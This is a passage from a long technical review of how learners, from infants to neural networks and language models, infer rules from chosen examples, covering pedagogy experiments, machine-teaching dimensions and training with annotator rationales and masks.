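The lesson taught children the squeak but made them less likely to find anything else. Interrupting the lesson largely removed this effect, even though the adult taught in the same manner (another section covers eye contact, naming and similar cues). An interrupted teacher might have had more to show, so seeing only the squeak was no longer evidence that there was nothing else to find.

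In a second experiment with 64 children, those who got the lesson directly tried an average of 3.1 kinds of action, and those who overheard the adult give it to another child tried 3.9. Children who overheard the adult give it to their own parent tried 5.3, and those who watched her squeak the toy for her own amusement tried 5.1. Bonawitz and colleagues explain that a lesson meant for another child suits someone who knows about as much as the listener, whereas a lesson for an adult might leave out things adults already know. Children may also have paid less attention to a lesson for their parent, which the researchers could not entirely rule out.

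The adult who squeaked the toy for fun was *doing* something with it, while the adult giving the lesson was *showing* how it worked. Shafto and colleagues explain why an observer can draw different conclusions from each. Someone who wants a light on takes the most direct action that turns it on. An observer learns that this action works, but not which other explanations of the mechanism are wrong. Someone teaching the mechanism picks an action whose result distinguishes between those explanations.

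Most records of human work were not made to teach. A support clerk's past tickets show a person clearing a queue. If they include no refund to a rude customer, that isn't evidence that the policy excludes one. If the shop asks clerks to demonstrate the policy, they can deliberately include such a case, but they also have to cover the policy thoroughly or say that they haven't. An assistant that reads demonstrations the way these children did could see three functions of a ten-function tool demonstrated and treat the other seven as unavailable.

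### Recursive and no-clash teaching

Learning theorists have worked out how few examples a teacher needs if the learner can take the teacher's help for granted. Zilles, Lange and colleagues (2011), in *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning*, start from the rules that are easiest to teach:

1. Find the rules with the smallest teaching sets in the whole class, and set them aside.
2. Find the rules with the smallest teaching sets among those that remain, ignoring the ones already set aside.
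3. Repeat until no rules are left.

The *recursive teaching dimension* is the size of the largest teaching set needed at any step. For the refund policy with lists of required features, it is 1. The empty list comes first, because a granted 0000 request fits no other list. Once that list is removed, a granted 1000 request fits only "faulty". Once the other one-feature lists are removed too, a granted 1100 request fits only "faulty and polite", and so on up to the full list. Under the ordinary definition, "faulty" needs two examples and the hardest lists need four.

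When the learner sees 1000 granted, it reasons that a teacher would have shown 0000 if the rule were the empty list, so the rule must be "faulty". In general, it picks the longest list that fits the examples.

The reduction in examples is larger for rules that can also require a feature to be absent. Zilles and colleagues give the example of two accepted inputs, 0100 and 0111. Most people would conclude that the rule requires the first feature to be absent and the second to be present, because a helpful teacher would not have kept an irrelevant feature constant. Two examples are enough for such a rule however many features there are, whereas an ordinary learner also needs a rejected example for each relevant feature. But a trusting learner treats every constant feature as a requirement, so if both messages happen to be in English, it will conclude that refunds are only for English speakers.

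In 1996, Goldman and Mathias proposed what is now the usual test for excluding secret codes, such as using the fifth input to mean the fifth rule. A learner that settles on a rule after seeing a teaching set must keep that rule when anyone adds more examples that are correct under it. The learner that picks the longest list passes, but the fifth-input code fails because adding the first input garbles the message.

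If two rules each fit the other's teaching set, the two sets combined are correct under both rules. The Goldman–Mathias test would then require the learner to keep both rules at once, which is impossible. A teaching scheme is *no-clash* if it contains no such pair of rules, and the *no-clash teaching dimension* is the smallest possible size of the largest teaching set in such a scheme. Any scheme that passes the test and presents all its examples together must have a largest teaching set at least this large.

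Passing the test does not prevent a teacher's mistake from misleading the learner. In the three-rule refund example, showing 10 for "faulty", 01 for "polite" and 11 for "both" is a no-clash scheme, and the Bayesian teacher converges on it too. But a manager who shows 11 by mistake will still lead the learner to infer "both".

The recursive and no-clash dimensions can differ. *Preference-Based Batch and Sequential Teaching* (Mansouri, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tabulates Warmuth's class, a set of ten rules over five inputs whose recursive dimension is 3 and whose no-clash dimension is 2. Any two labelled inputs that fit one of the ten rules also fit another, so no two examples single out a rule for the recursive procedure to start from. The no-clash scheme needs only two examples per rule. It teaches the rule 11000 (yes to the first two inputs only) by showing that the rule accepts inputs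 1 and 2. The rule 11010 also fits those labels, but a teacher of that rule would have shown that it accepts inputs 2 and 4, and 11000 rejects input 4.

Theorists want to know how these numbers relate to the VC dimension, which measures how hard a class is to learn from random examples. In *Quadratic Upper Bound for Recursive Teaching Dimension of Finite VC Classes*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2017) proved that a class with VC dimension d has a recursive dimension of at most about 39d². The largest ratio of recursive dimension to VC dimension they reported for any known class was 5/3, so the true bound may be far lower. Whether some fixed multiple of d is always enough is still a big open problem, according to Simon and Telle (2026) in *Matching-based Parameters in Machine Teaching*. They also note that some researchers have recently called the Goldman–Mathias test unnatural for certain applications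 and replaced it with other conditions.

It is also not known whether the no-clash dimension can ever exceed the VC dimension, d. Liu and Li (2026), in *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension*, offer a proof that it cannot. One step assumes that at every stage, some set of d labelled inputs fits exactly one remaining rule. This assumption fails for Warmuth's class, because it would also imply a recursive dimension of at most d, and that class has a VC dimension of 2 and a recursive dimension of 3. Khazaliya and Kuske (2026), in *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs*, still called the question open in October 2026 and proved the bound for one family of classes based on graphs.

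### Language models reading examples in a prompt

These savings depend on the learner reasoning about how its examples came about. A language model could do this with examples in its prompt, since it has read a great deal of human teaching. Experiments have tested whether models apply the size principle, mostly with the *number game*, in which a program produces a few numbers between 1 and 100 and the player judges which other numbers it would produce.

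Padmanabhan and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B, on 146 sets of numbers and 181 sets of cities. Given 93, 43, 83 and 53, people strongly favour "ends in 3" over "odd", as the size principle predicts, with a ratio of (50/10)⁴ = 625 to 1. The models showed no strong preference when asked without further information. When the prompt also listed the properties of each number (odd, ends in 3, and so on), they began to show one, and GPT-4o came close to the human pattern. So the models could use the principle but didn't come up with the competing rules on their own.

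OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, erred in the other direction. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, compared the model's answers and people's answers with several Bayesian models. Their measure of mismatch runs from 0 (identical) to 1.

| Bayesian model | People | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.36 | 0.56 |
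| Full model without the size principle | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Choice of the concept that makes the examples most likely | 0.66 | 0.42 |

The last model always picks the narrowest concept that fits, so when given a single number, it picks that number alone. This matches o1-mini, which rarely generalizes from one example. Surprisingly, the human answers fit slightly better without the size principle, so it is less certain that the principle describes people than the 625 to 1 example suggests.

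Newer models can still settle on a broad rule too quickly. *CogGym*, a 2026 collection of human experiments rerun on language models, includes a case in which the program has produced 15, 39 and 35. Only 18% of the 11 participants thought 41 was likely to come next. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 each said yes in all ten runs, because 41 is odd like the others. "Odd" covers 50 numbers and "from 15 to 39" covers 25, so the size principle favours the narrower range by 8 to 1. The researchers picked this case because models and people disagreed sharply, so it does not show how often this happens.

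In none of these number games did the prompt tell the model whether a teacher had picked the numbers. An overseer can test for that by copying the design of the line experiment:

1. Write a prompt with a few examples that share an irrelevant feature.
2. Make two versions, one stating that an expert chose the examples to teach the rule and the other that they are a random sample of past cases.
3. Ask the model about new cases that lack the shared feature, and compare how often it applies the rule.

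If the answers differ, the model takes the source of the examples into account, and the prompt should describe that source truthfully. If they don't, the overseer has to vary the irrelevant feature or name it. The test takes only a few hundred queries.

### Language models as teachers

An overseer could also have a language model choose the examples. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models choose what to teach by working out what the learner doesn't know. In the task, a learner collects rewards while moving down a network of points, but knows only some of the connections between them. The teacher sees the whole network and one path the learner took, and can reveal one connection.

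A shortcut is to reveal the connection between the most valuable points. This fails if the learner already knows it or can't reach it. The best teacher instead infers from the path which connections the learner probably lacks. For each connection x, it then computes the expected gain

U(x) = Σ P(T | path) · [V(T with x) − V(T)]

where T is a possible state of the learner's knowledge and V(T) is the most reward a learner with that knowledge can collect.

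This ideal teacher best accounted for most models' choices. Some people reasoned about the learner, while others used shortcuts and scored lower. Most models scored in the range of the first group. A few models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, used a mixture of strategies.

People taught better when they first marked three connections that the learner might not know, and the improvement lasted after they stopped marking. The models also marked sensible connections, but they didn't consistently teach better afterwards, and some got worse. An overseer should therefore judge a model's chosen examples by what the learner does with them, even if the model's description of the learner sounds right.

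The learner in this experiment always took the best path it knew of, which makes it easy to infer what it didn't know. A neural network in training is much harder to interpret, and the experiment doesn't show that a language model can predict which feature such a network will learn.

### Training by gradient descent

When a model learns from its training data, and not just from a prompt, nothing in the procedure asks why the overseer chose an example. Ordinary supervised training adjusts the weights θ to reduce

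−Σ log p(label | input, θ)

The formula does not include the probability that someone would choose this input. A granted 11 request changes the weights in the same way whether a teacher picked it from a thousand cases or it was the first in the file. So the procedure in effect assumes weak sampling.

During pretraining, language models also learn to predict whole texts, including the inputs, so they learn which inputs are common. This may be how they learn to interpret examples in a prompt. But the weight update still has no term for a teacher's intentions.

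A trained model can still look as if it had reasoned about the teacher when it hasn't. After training on 1111 and 0000, the support vector machine weighted all four features equally, as a clerk might after concluding that they all matter. It did so only because of its penalty on large weights.

An overseer who trains by gradient descent therefore can't rely on the small sets of examples that work for a trusting learner. A trusting learner can infer from one granted 1000 request that the rule is "faulty", but the network also needs refused requests, and enough of both kinds to outweigh its biases. It also doesn't treat the omission of rude customers from the data as a signal.

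A model can thus treat the same examples differently depending on whether they are in its prompt or its training data. It may infer the right rule from five well-chosen examples in a prompt, then learn the wrong one when the overseer fine-tunes it on those five. Trying examples in a prompt is an easy way to find ambiguous ones, but the overseer still has to run the disagreement test on the fine-tuned model.

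## Eye contact, naming and other cues that mark a lesson

A learner has to know that someone chose its examples before it can draw extra conclusions from that choice. In the experiment with lines, Shafto and colleagues told people so. Adults usually show this to a child by making eye contact, saying the child's name or speaking in a high, lively voice before they demonstrate something. Psychologists call a signal that a message is meant for the receiver an *ostensive cue*. An overseer might hope to mark training examples in a similar way, to mean "learn something general from this one". Most of the evidence on what such cues can do comes from infants.

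Csibra and Gergely, in *Natural pedagogy* (2009), proposed that human communication is adapted to pass on general knowledge in this way. Learning something general normally takes many observations. But someone who watches a demonstration of how to open one milk carton learns how to open that kind of carton. The theory makes three claims about infants:

1. They notice ostensive cues.
2. After such a cue, they expect the adult to refer to something, and they look for it.
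3. They take what the adult shows them as true of the whole kind of object, and not only of this object here and now.

An infant could enjoy eye contact without expecting anything to follow, or look where an adult looks without generalizing from what it sees. Evidence of either behavior therefore doesn't show that these cues lead infants to generalize, which is mostly what an overseer needs to know.

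### Noticing the cue

The first claim has the firmest support. Newborns look longer at faces whose eyes are directed at them, and Csibra and Gergely point out that this preference disappears when the faces are upside down. Newborns also prefer the high-pitched speech that adults use with babies, even if their own parents have been deaf from birth. At four months, a smile with raised eyebrows produces the same brain response as eye contact, but only if the person has already looked at the infant.

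Heyes (2016), in *Natural Pedagogy and Cultural Pedagogy*, accepts that infants attend to such cues but doubts that this attention evolved for teaching. In the newborn studies, the faces with a direct gaze also looked more face-like, partly because more of the dark iris was visible. Very young gibbons and rhesus monkeys also show signs of preferring a direct gaze. Infants may like high-pitched speech because hearing matures first at high frequencies. They also like events that respond to their own actions, which the theory counts as a third ostensive cue. But newly hatched quail, too, are more willing to approach a call they have heard in response to their own cries. Heyes concludes that these preferences probably serve bonding and social learning in general.

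### Expecting something to look at

The main evidence for the second claim is an experiment that Senju and Csibra published in 2008. Six-month-olds watched videos of an actor turning towards one of two objects. They followed her gaze if she had first looked at them, but not if a cartoon had appeared over her lowered head instead. In a second experiment, they also followed her gaze after the cartoon if a voice greeted them in infant-directed speech.

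Csibra and Gergely also describe 13-month-old infants who watched an adult look and point behind a barrier while saying "It's a spoon!" The infants expected to find a spoon there. They did not expect one when a man looked and pointed while a woman's voice said the words, so hearing a word together with a gesture was not enough.

In *Is ostension any more than attention?*, Szufnarowska, Rohlfing and colleagues (2014) tested whether any eye-catching movement would make infants follow a gaze. Twenty-two six-month-olds watched actors do one of five things and then turn to one of two toys. In one case the actor shivered with lowered eyes, which grabs attention but doesn't address anyone. The researchers scored each infant by how often it looked first at the toy the actor had turned to rather than the other one.

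| What the actor did first | Time spent looking at her head (ms) | Effect size as published | Effect size recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked at the infant | 1,458 | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| Shivered, eyes lowered | 1,501 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Nodded, eyes lowered | 1,503 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Nodded while looking at the infant | 1,566 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Nothing | 1,196 | no gaze following | no gaze following |

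Infants followed an adult's gaze about as well after the adult shivered as after eye contact. Szufnarowska and colleagues concluded that a central claim of the theory is false. Gredebäck, Astor and Fawcett reached the same conclusion in their 2018 paper, *Gaze following is not dependent on ostensive cues*.

Csibra, Hernik and colleagues, in *For the record*, replied to the 2014 study with a list of objections:

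- **Effect sizes.** The published values fit the formula 2t/√(n − 1), which is meant for comparing two groups. Here t is the average score divided by its standard error and n is the number of infants. For a single group the formula is t/√n, which gives the smaller values in the last column.
- **Significance.** The study used one-tailed tests, which are more lenient than the two-tailed tests usual in this field. A two-tailed test with 22 infants requires a t of at least 2.08. Eye contact reached 2.16 and shivering 2.05.
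- **Carry-over.** Every infant saw all five actions, so the effect of one video could have spilled over into the next. Senju and Csibra had used separate groups to avoid this.
- **Missed head turns.** When the actor did nothing, infants looked at her head for about a quarter of a second less than in any other condition, so they may have missed the turn.
- **An undefined explanation.** If "attention" just means whatever makes infants follow a gaze, it can't explain why they follow it.

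The statistical objections weaken the study but don't restore support for the original claim. Only one of the two cues, eye contact or shivering, had a statistically significant effect, but their recalculated effects are nearly identical. The data therefore give no sign that eye contact did anything that shivering did not, although a modest difference could easily go undetected in a sample of 22 infants.

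Heyes criticizes the 2008 experiment because the actor's head started raised in the eye-contact videos but lowered in the cartoon videos, and the second movement may have been harder to track. Infants might also have had trouble looking away from the cartoon. The follow-up with the greeting showed that infants could track the movement, but it did not show why eye contact had worked better than the cartoon.

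In Heyes's account, infants learn to follow gazes through ordinary interaction. They find that they are more likely to see something interesting if they follow the gaze of a person who has just made eye contact with them. Adult dogs respond to human gaze in a similar way, and Heyes suspects they learn it from people too.

### Taking one object as an example of its kind

Yoon, Johnson and Csibra tested the third claim in 2008 with nine-month-olds. An object's appearance helps in recognizing others of its kind, whereas its position is temporary. If the claim is right, a cue should make infants remember an object's appearance better and its position worse.

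In some videos, an actress looked at the infant, said "Hey baby!" and pointed at an unfamiliar object. In others, she looked at the object, said "What's this?" in an ordinary voice and reached for it. Screens then hid the object for a few seconds. When the screens opened, the object was unchanged, had moved, or had been replaced by a different one. Infants tend to look longer at things that surprise them. After the pointing, they looked longer if the object was a different one, and after the reaching, they looked longer if it had moved.

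Silverstein, Gliga and colleagues tried twice to replicate this in *Probing communication-induced memory biases in preverbal infants* (2019). The original actress had pointed for 6.8 seconds but reached for only 4.5 seconds, so they made the two actions equally long. In their first attempt, infants tended to look longer at a new object whether or not the actress had addressed them. Csibra then told them that the screens in the 2008 study had stayed closed for three seconds, not the five reported, and that the analysis had included only infants who watched the closed screens throughout. None of the infants in the first attempt had met that criterion. The second attempt used the corrected delay and this criterion, and found no memory effect.

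| Study | Infants analysed | Remembered with cues | Remembered without cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2008 | 24 | Appearance | Position |
| Live version by Okumura and colleagues, 2016 | 28 | Appearance | Both |
| First replication attempt, 2019 | 24 | Appearance | Appearance |
| Second replication attempt, 2019 | 24 | Neither | Neither |

Silverstein and colleagues calculated that the first-look results of the second attempt were about four times as likely if the cues made no difference as if they did. But those infants showed no memory of the object in either condition, so the test may have failed to measure memory. The second attempt also excluded about 70% of the infants tested, leaving 24 of 79, while the original study excluded 57%. FORRT's *Communication-induced memory biases in preverbal infants*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two failed replications, but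 both appear to refer to Silverstein and colleagues' paper.

Thiele, Kalinke and colleagues (2023) registered their predictions in advance for *Direct and Observed Joint Attention Modulate 9-Month-Old Infants' Object Encoding* and based their procedure on the live version from 2016. An adult on a screen looked either at the infant or to the side, before and after looking at an object. Among 36 infants, eye contact increased the time spent looking at a new object but had no effect on the response to a new position. This supports the idea that eye contact helps infants remember an object's appearance, but not that it does so at the expense of remembering its position.

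Another 36 infants watched two adults make eye contact with each other but never with the infant. The results were the same. This fits poorly with natural pedagogy, which holds that a cue matters because infants take it to mean that the message is for them. It fits better with a simpler account in which infants learn more about objects that people attend to together.

*Infants learn enduring functions of novel tools from action demonstrations* (Hernik and Csibra, 2015) approached the third claim differently. A belief about a kind should survive an exception, just as people still believe that dogs bark after meeting a silent one. Infants aged 13½ months watched eight short films in which a pair of hands lowered an upturned flower pot over a banana, twisted the pot and lifted it off. One pot always turned an unpeeled banana into a peeled one, and the other did the reverse. In the tests, the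 pot already covered the banana at the start, and the result either matched or contradicted what that pot had done before.

Only the soundtrack of the films differed between groups. Some infants heard a woman they had just met say "Hello baby" and promise in a lively voice to show them something. Others heard a stranger address "ladies and gentlemen" in a flat tone. These are the numbers of infants who looked longer at the wrong result:

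| | Voice addressing the infant | Voice addressing other people |
|---|---|---|
| No exception shown before the tests | 12 of 16 | 12 of 16 in the first pair of tests, 5 of 16 in the second |
| One exception shown before the tests | 11 of 16 | 4 of 16 |

Infants in both groups learned what to expect from the pots. A single contrary result, whether in the first tests or just before them, erased that expectation when the voice had addressed other people, but not when it had addressed the infant. Both groups watched about 97% of the films, so the friendly voice didn't work merely by keeping the infants' eyes on the screen.

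Another 16 infants heard the friendly voice but saw bananas come out of the pots unchanged. They showed no sign of linking either pot with a result, so the cue did not make infants generalize from whatever they happened to see together.

The groups were small, and for the 16 infants who heard the friendly voice and saw an exception, the difference was statistically significant on one test but not on another (p = 0.042 and 0.093). The two soundtracks differed in tone, wording and the infant's familiarity with the speaker, so the effect can't be attributed to any one of these. The tests used the same two pots as the films, so they show that the belief was durable, but not that infants would apply it to other pots of the same kind.

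Hernik and Csibra compare their result with a 2012 study by Butler and Markman, in which four-year-olds learned what an unfamiliar object could do. When an adult had demonstrated this as a lesson, the children's later exploration suggested that they held on to the idea despite evidence against it. Children who saw the same action without being taught gave up the idea more readily.

### Which feature the learner generalizes

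Even if a cue makes a learner generalize, the learner may pick the wrong feature. In a classic task, an adult repeatedly hides a toy under container A, and an infant finds it there each time. The adult then hides it under container B while the infant watches. Many infants around the age of one still search under A.

Jacob (2009), in *The scope of natural pedagogy theory (I)*, reports how often ten-month-olds made this mistake in an experiment that Topál and colleagues published in 2008:

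| How the adult hid the toy | Infants who kept searching under A |
|---|---|
| Looking at the infant, smiling and talking | 86% |
| Turned away from the infant | 43% |
| Behind a curtain, with only the toy visible | 36% |

The infants in the first group, who saw the friendly cues, made twice as many errors. According to natural pedagogy, they took the repeated hiding as a lesson that toys like this belong under A, which the adult had not meant to teach. The smiling face might also have distracted them from the toy's last move, so the figures don't prove this explanation.

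A second set of experiments kept the cues the same and varied the situation. In a study by Gergely, Bekkering and Király, *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds*, an adult spoke to the infant, pretended to be cold and put a blanket around her shoulders, then leaned forward and switched on a light box with her forehead. Jacob recounts that 69% of infants later used their heads if her hands had been free on the table, compared with 21% if she had needed both hands to hold the blanket.

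Király, Csibra and Gergely, in *Beyond rational imitation* (2013), attribute the difference to whether the situation already explains why the adult used her head. If her hands are busy, using her head is the obvious way to touch the box, so the lesson is only that touching it turns on the light. Using her head when her hands are free is an odd choice, and infants treat it as part of the lesson. In the original study, every infant also pressed the box by hand, typically first, so the many who copied the head touch did so despite knowing an easier method.

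In Király and colleagues' own experiment, infants copied the unusual action only if the adult had addressed them first. Heyes notes that the two groups also differed in other ways. The infants whom the adult addressed sat opposite her at a table, while the others watched from the floor two metres away and moved to the table only for the test. Heyes also cites three results that don't fit the theory well:

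- Beisert and colleagues (2012) let infants get used to the adult in her blanket before the demonstration. Infants then copied the head touch as often when her hands had been busy as when they had been free, which suggests that the blanket had originally distracted them.
- Pinkham and Jaswal (2011) found that 18-month-olds who had already discovered that their hands worked did not copy the head touch, despite the cues.
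- Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011) found that addressing three-year-olds made no difference to how they imitated a different set of actions.

Words can direct a learner to a feature more precisely. Csibra and Gergely describe toddlers who watched an adult make a toy mouse hop across a table into a house. The toddlers tended to put the mouse in the house without making it hop, but they copied the hopping more often if the adult had first told them that the mouse lives in the house. They already knew where the mouse was going, so the hopping was the only new information the demonstration could convey.

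### Marking lessons for a model

None of these experiments involved a neural network, so applying their results to training one is an inference. The most direct inference is that a mark such as "this case shows our policy" applies to the whole example and doesn't identify a feature. If the shop attaches that line to one of its old granted requests (1111), all 15 lists of required features still fit, and a trusting learner may conclude that all four features matter. The mark is therefore worth adding only to examples that already separate the features, or alongside words that name the right feature.

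The toy mouse example suggests a way to narrow what a model learns without naming the feature. If an overseer wants a model to learn the tone of a reply and not the facts in it, the prompt can supply the facts. A model that can already predict the facts from the prompt has little left to learn about them, so training mostly changes its tone. This doesn't depend on the model working out anyone's intentions.

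The learner must also respond to the mark. In ordinary fine-tuning, the mark is just more text in the input, so it can affect how broadly the model generalizes only through what the model learned earlier. If Csibra and Gergely are right that infants evolved to respond to such marks, the infant studies give little reason to expect the same of a network. Heyes's account is more encouraging because it implies that a learner can acquire this response from experience.

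An overseer could try to provide that experience. In an earlier stage of training, marked examples from many different tasks would follow rules that also hold for new cases, while unmarked examples would include one-off exceptions and mistakes. The model would do better on the new cases if it relied on the marked examples. Language models may already have learned something similar from textbooks and manuals, but an overseer shouldn't assume so without a test. (A later section covers labels that developers have trained models to read.)

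An overseer can adapt the earlier prompt test, which compared examples presented as a lesson with examples presented as a random sample. The infant experiments suggest adding an exception and a third version of the prompt. The overseer gives the model a few examples that follow a rule, then one that breaks it, and asks about new cases. The prompt comes in three versions:

1. An opening line presents the examples as a lesson for the reader.
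2. An opening line presents them as past records.
3. An equally long and eye-catching opening line has nothing to do with teaching, like the shivering in Szufnarowska and colleagues' videos.

If the model follows the rule more often in the first version than in the other two, the mark does more than attract attention. If the third version works as well as the first, any conspicuous text would work. The new cases should also serve as a disagreement test, because the model may have learned the wrong rule. The test takes little effort, but teaching a model to respond to the mark requires a new training set covering many tasks.

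If the mark works, the model should make mistakes similar to the infants'. It would apply accidental features of the marked examples to new cases, as the ten-month-olds may have done with the container. It might also keep following a marked rule after seeing evidence against it, as the infants did with the flower pots. That persistence is useful if the contrary example is a clerk's mistake. But if the shop has changed its policy, persistence is harmful, and the overseer should mark the new examples as lessons and remove the mark from the old ones.

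## Asking annotators to mark or explain their reasons

An annotator can show which feature of an example matters by giving a *rationale*, an indication of why the label is right. A line such as "this case shows our policy" can't do this because it applies to the whole example. Rationales can be highlighted words, marked regions of an image, named features or written explanations. People usually need some reason before they can choose a label, so much of the extra work is recording that reason.

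### What a reason rules out

In the shop's refund data, 15 lists of required features fit the labels. A clerk who adds a reason to a single granted request can eliminate many of these lists:

| Rationale | Lists that remain |
|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| Highlights "arrived with a cracked lid" | 8 |
| Marks the polite phrases as irrelevant | 7 |
| Marks politeness, length and weekday as irrelevant | 1 |
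| Writes "because the item was faulty, and for no other reason" | 1 |

Highlighting a feature shows that it matters but not that other features don't, so the learner could still infer the rule "faulty and polite." The clerk can also highlight only what is in the text, so they can't highlight a feature such as the weekday. Marking features as irrelevant identifies the rule only if the clerk thinks of every spurious feature. A written explanation can rule out all other features at once, if the learner can interpret it.

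Ordinary training uses only inputs and labels, so developers have to turn a rationale into extra examples, an extra term in the loss or an extra output for the model to produce.

A model that could find the reasons itself would save annotators work. Some classifiers first select a few words and then predict the label from those words alone. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy Explanation*, show why labels may not be enough to train the selection. In beer reviews, comments on aroma and palate tend to agree, so either predicts the aroma rating about equally well. Their remedy is a score that favours words that are both necessary and sufficient for the label. In a simulation where the spurious feature was a noisy copy of a real one, this score picked out the right features. When the correlation is complete, as with an exact copy, the data cannot distinguish the two features,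 so the reason has to come from elsewhere.

### Lower confidence without the evidence

Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, had annotators highlight the phrases in film reviews that would persuade someone to see the film or avoid it. For each highlighted phrase, they made a copy of the review without it. The classifier, a support vector machine, then had to be less confident about the copy than about the original:

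y · (w·x − w·v) ≥ μ

Here x is the review, v the copy, w the classifier's weights and y the label (+1 or −1). The overseer chooses the required drop μ. Training allows violations of the condition but penalizes them, as it does for ordinary examples.

Suppose we train such a machine, with a constant term, on one granted request (1111) and one refused one (0000). The clerk highlights the fault, so the copy is 0111 and the condition says that the weight on the fault must be at least μ. If the machine meets every condition exactly, the smallest weights that fit are:

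| Required drop μ | Weight on the fault | Weight on each other feature | Rude customer, broken kettle | Polite customer, working kettle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 0.5 | 0.5 | no refund | refund |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.17 | refund | no refund |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | refund | no refund |

The highlight changes nothing if μ is small, because the machine already gives the fault that much weight. With a larger μ, the fault accounts for more of the score, and the penalty on large weights shrinks the other weights. The clerk doesn't have to decide what the shop should do with the copy, because the copy isn't a labelled example. Counterfactual editing would require that decision, because the edited request needs a new label.

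Zaidan and colleagues found that annotators' highlights raised a classifier's accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2% when it was trained on 1,600 reviews. The test reviews were ordinary ones, so the gain doesn't show whether the classifier relied less on spurious words. Training without the highlighted phrases lowered accuracy, and training on those phrases alone lowered it further. The unmarked text evidently held useful evidence too, so an overseer shouldn't treat all of it as irrelevant.

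They also proposed a different approach, which Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, developed into a model of how an annotator who knows the right weights θ chooses what to highlight. Training then looks for the weights that maximize the product, over all examples, of

p(label | input, θ) · p(highlights | input, label, θ)

The second factor lets the learner infer which weights would have led an annotator to mark these phrases, much as a learner who trusts a teacher infers why the teacher picked an example.

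### Penalties on irrelevant inputs

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, start from the opposite kind of mark. The annotator supplies a mask A, which is 1 for each part of an input that should not matter and 0 elsewhere. Training then penalizes the model's *input gradient* at the masked places, meaning how much its output changes when those values change slightly. The loss is

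L = Σ −log p(right answer) + λ₁ · Σ (A · ∂/∂x Σₖ log pₖ)² + λ₂ · Σ θ²

where pₖ is the probability the model gives to class k. The first term rewards right answers, the second penalizes sensitivity to masked inputs, and the third is the usual penalty on large weights.

A small example is a model that scores requests by z = w₁·fault + w₂·politeness − 2 and grants a refund with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The mask covers politeness. With two classes, the gradient in the second term is −w₂·tanh(z/2). The data again contain only 11 (refund) and 00 (no refund).

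| Weights (fault, politeness) | z for 11 and 00 | Right-answer loss per example | Penalty per example, before λ₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 2 and −2 | 0.127 | 2.32 |
| 4, 0 | 2 and −2 | 0.127 | 0 |

The labels can't distinguish these two models, and the penalty on large weights slightly favours the first one, since 2² + 2² is less than 4². The mask makes the second one clearly better.

Accuracy on held-back data from the same source can't guide the choice of λ₁, because those data contain the same spurious correlation. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equal, which in this example happens when λ₁ is roughly 0.05. Being off by a factor of ten made little difference in their tests, but a much larger λ₁ lowered the model's accuracy to chance. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) also recommends keeping the terms at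 a similar size.

One test of the method used Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a grey patch in one corner. The patch's shade indicates the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. A network that scored 96% on the normal digits scored 55% on this test. With masks over the patches, it scored as well as it had on the normal digits.

Masks can work even when only a small fraction of the examples have them. In a simpler task with 5 × 5 images, two rules fitted the labels, and the network always learned the easier one, which compared the colours of the corners. Masking the corners in about 5% of the images made it learn the other rule. When every training batch included the masked images, 50 of them (0.2% of the data) were enough.

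Masks can also reduce the number of labels needed. A network trained to ignore everything except the corners reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 images, compared with almost 10,000 without masks. But masking only the corners lowered accuracy until the training set was large enough. Ross and colleagues suspect that the remaining rule was harder to learn from labels and positions. An overseer who masks an easy feature should therefore expect to need more data for the intended one.

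### Regions supplied by another model

One mask can serve a whole data set if the irrelevant part always appears in the same few places. Otherwise, someone has to draw a mask for each image. In *Vision-Language Guided Evidence Alignment for Robust Classification*, Yang (2026) automates this with a method called Right for the Right Regions. The overseer supplies the word "bird" and a list of background terms, and a vision-language model, trained on images and text together, finds the bird in each training image.

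1. The vision-language model produces a map of the relevant region for each image.
2. The classifier trains on the labels alone for a while.
3. Training then adds a penalty for the difference between that map and the classifier's own *class activation map*, which shows how much each part of the image adds to the score for the right class.

To compare the maps, the method rescales each to sum to 1. If P is the map from the vision-language model and Q the classifier's map, the loss becomes

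L = classification loss + λ · Σ P · log(P/Q)

Suppose P puts 90% of the evidence on the bird. Before multiplying by λ, the penalty is 0.79 for a classifier that puts 30% there and 0.04 for one that puts 80% there.

Yang used a version of Waterbirds in which every land bird in the training images appears on a land background and every waterbird on a water background. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background, and the percentage of test images in which the classifier's map peaks on the bird. GALS also uses regions from a vision-language model, and AFR retrains the last layer with more weight on examples the classifier gets wrong.

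| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Map peaks on the bird |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 40.3 | 46.5 |
| Equal weight for both classes | 32.9 | 59.3 |
| AFR | 38.4 | 61.6 |
| GALS | 57.2 | 59.3 |
| Right for the Right Regions | 84.8 | 74.7 |

How the classifier used the regions mattered more than their quality. When Yang fed the same maps into a penalty on input gradients, worst-group accuracy was 40.9%, no better than with ordinary training. With GALS's maps and the new loss, it was 76.2%. Accuracy also depended on the schedule. It was 63.4% when both parts of the loss started together, and 44.6% when training on the maps came before training on the labels.

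These results depend on validation images that many overseers lack. Yang chose the settings for each method in 50 trials on images that show each kind of bird equally often on both backgrounds. An overseer whose images show each kind of bird on only one background couldn't tune the method this way. Decoy MNIST is a better test, because its validation images came from the confounded training set and Yang reused the settings from Waterbirds. Accuracy on the worst digit was 95.8%, up from 0% with ordinary training.

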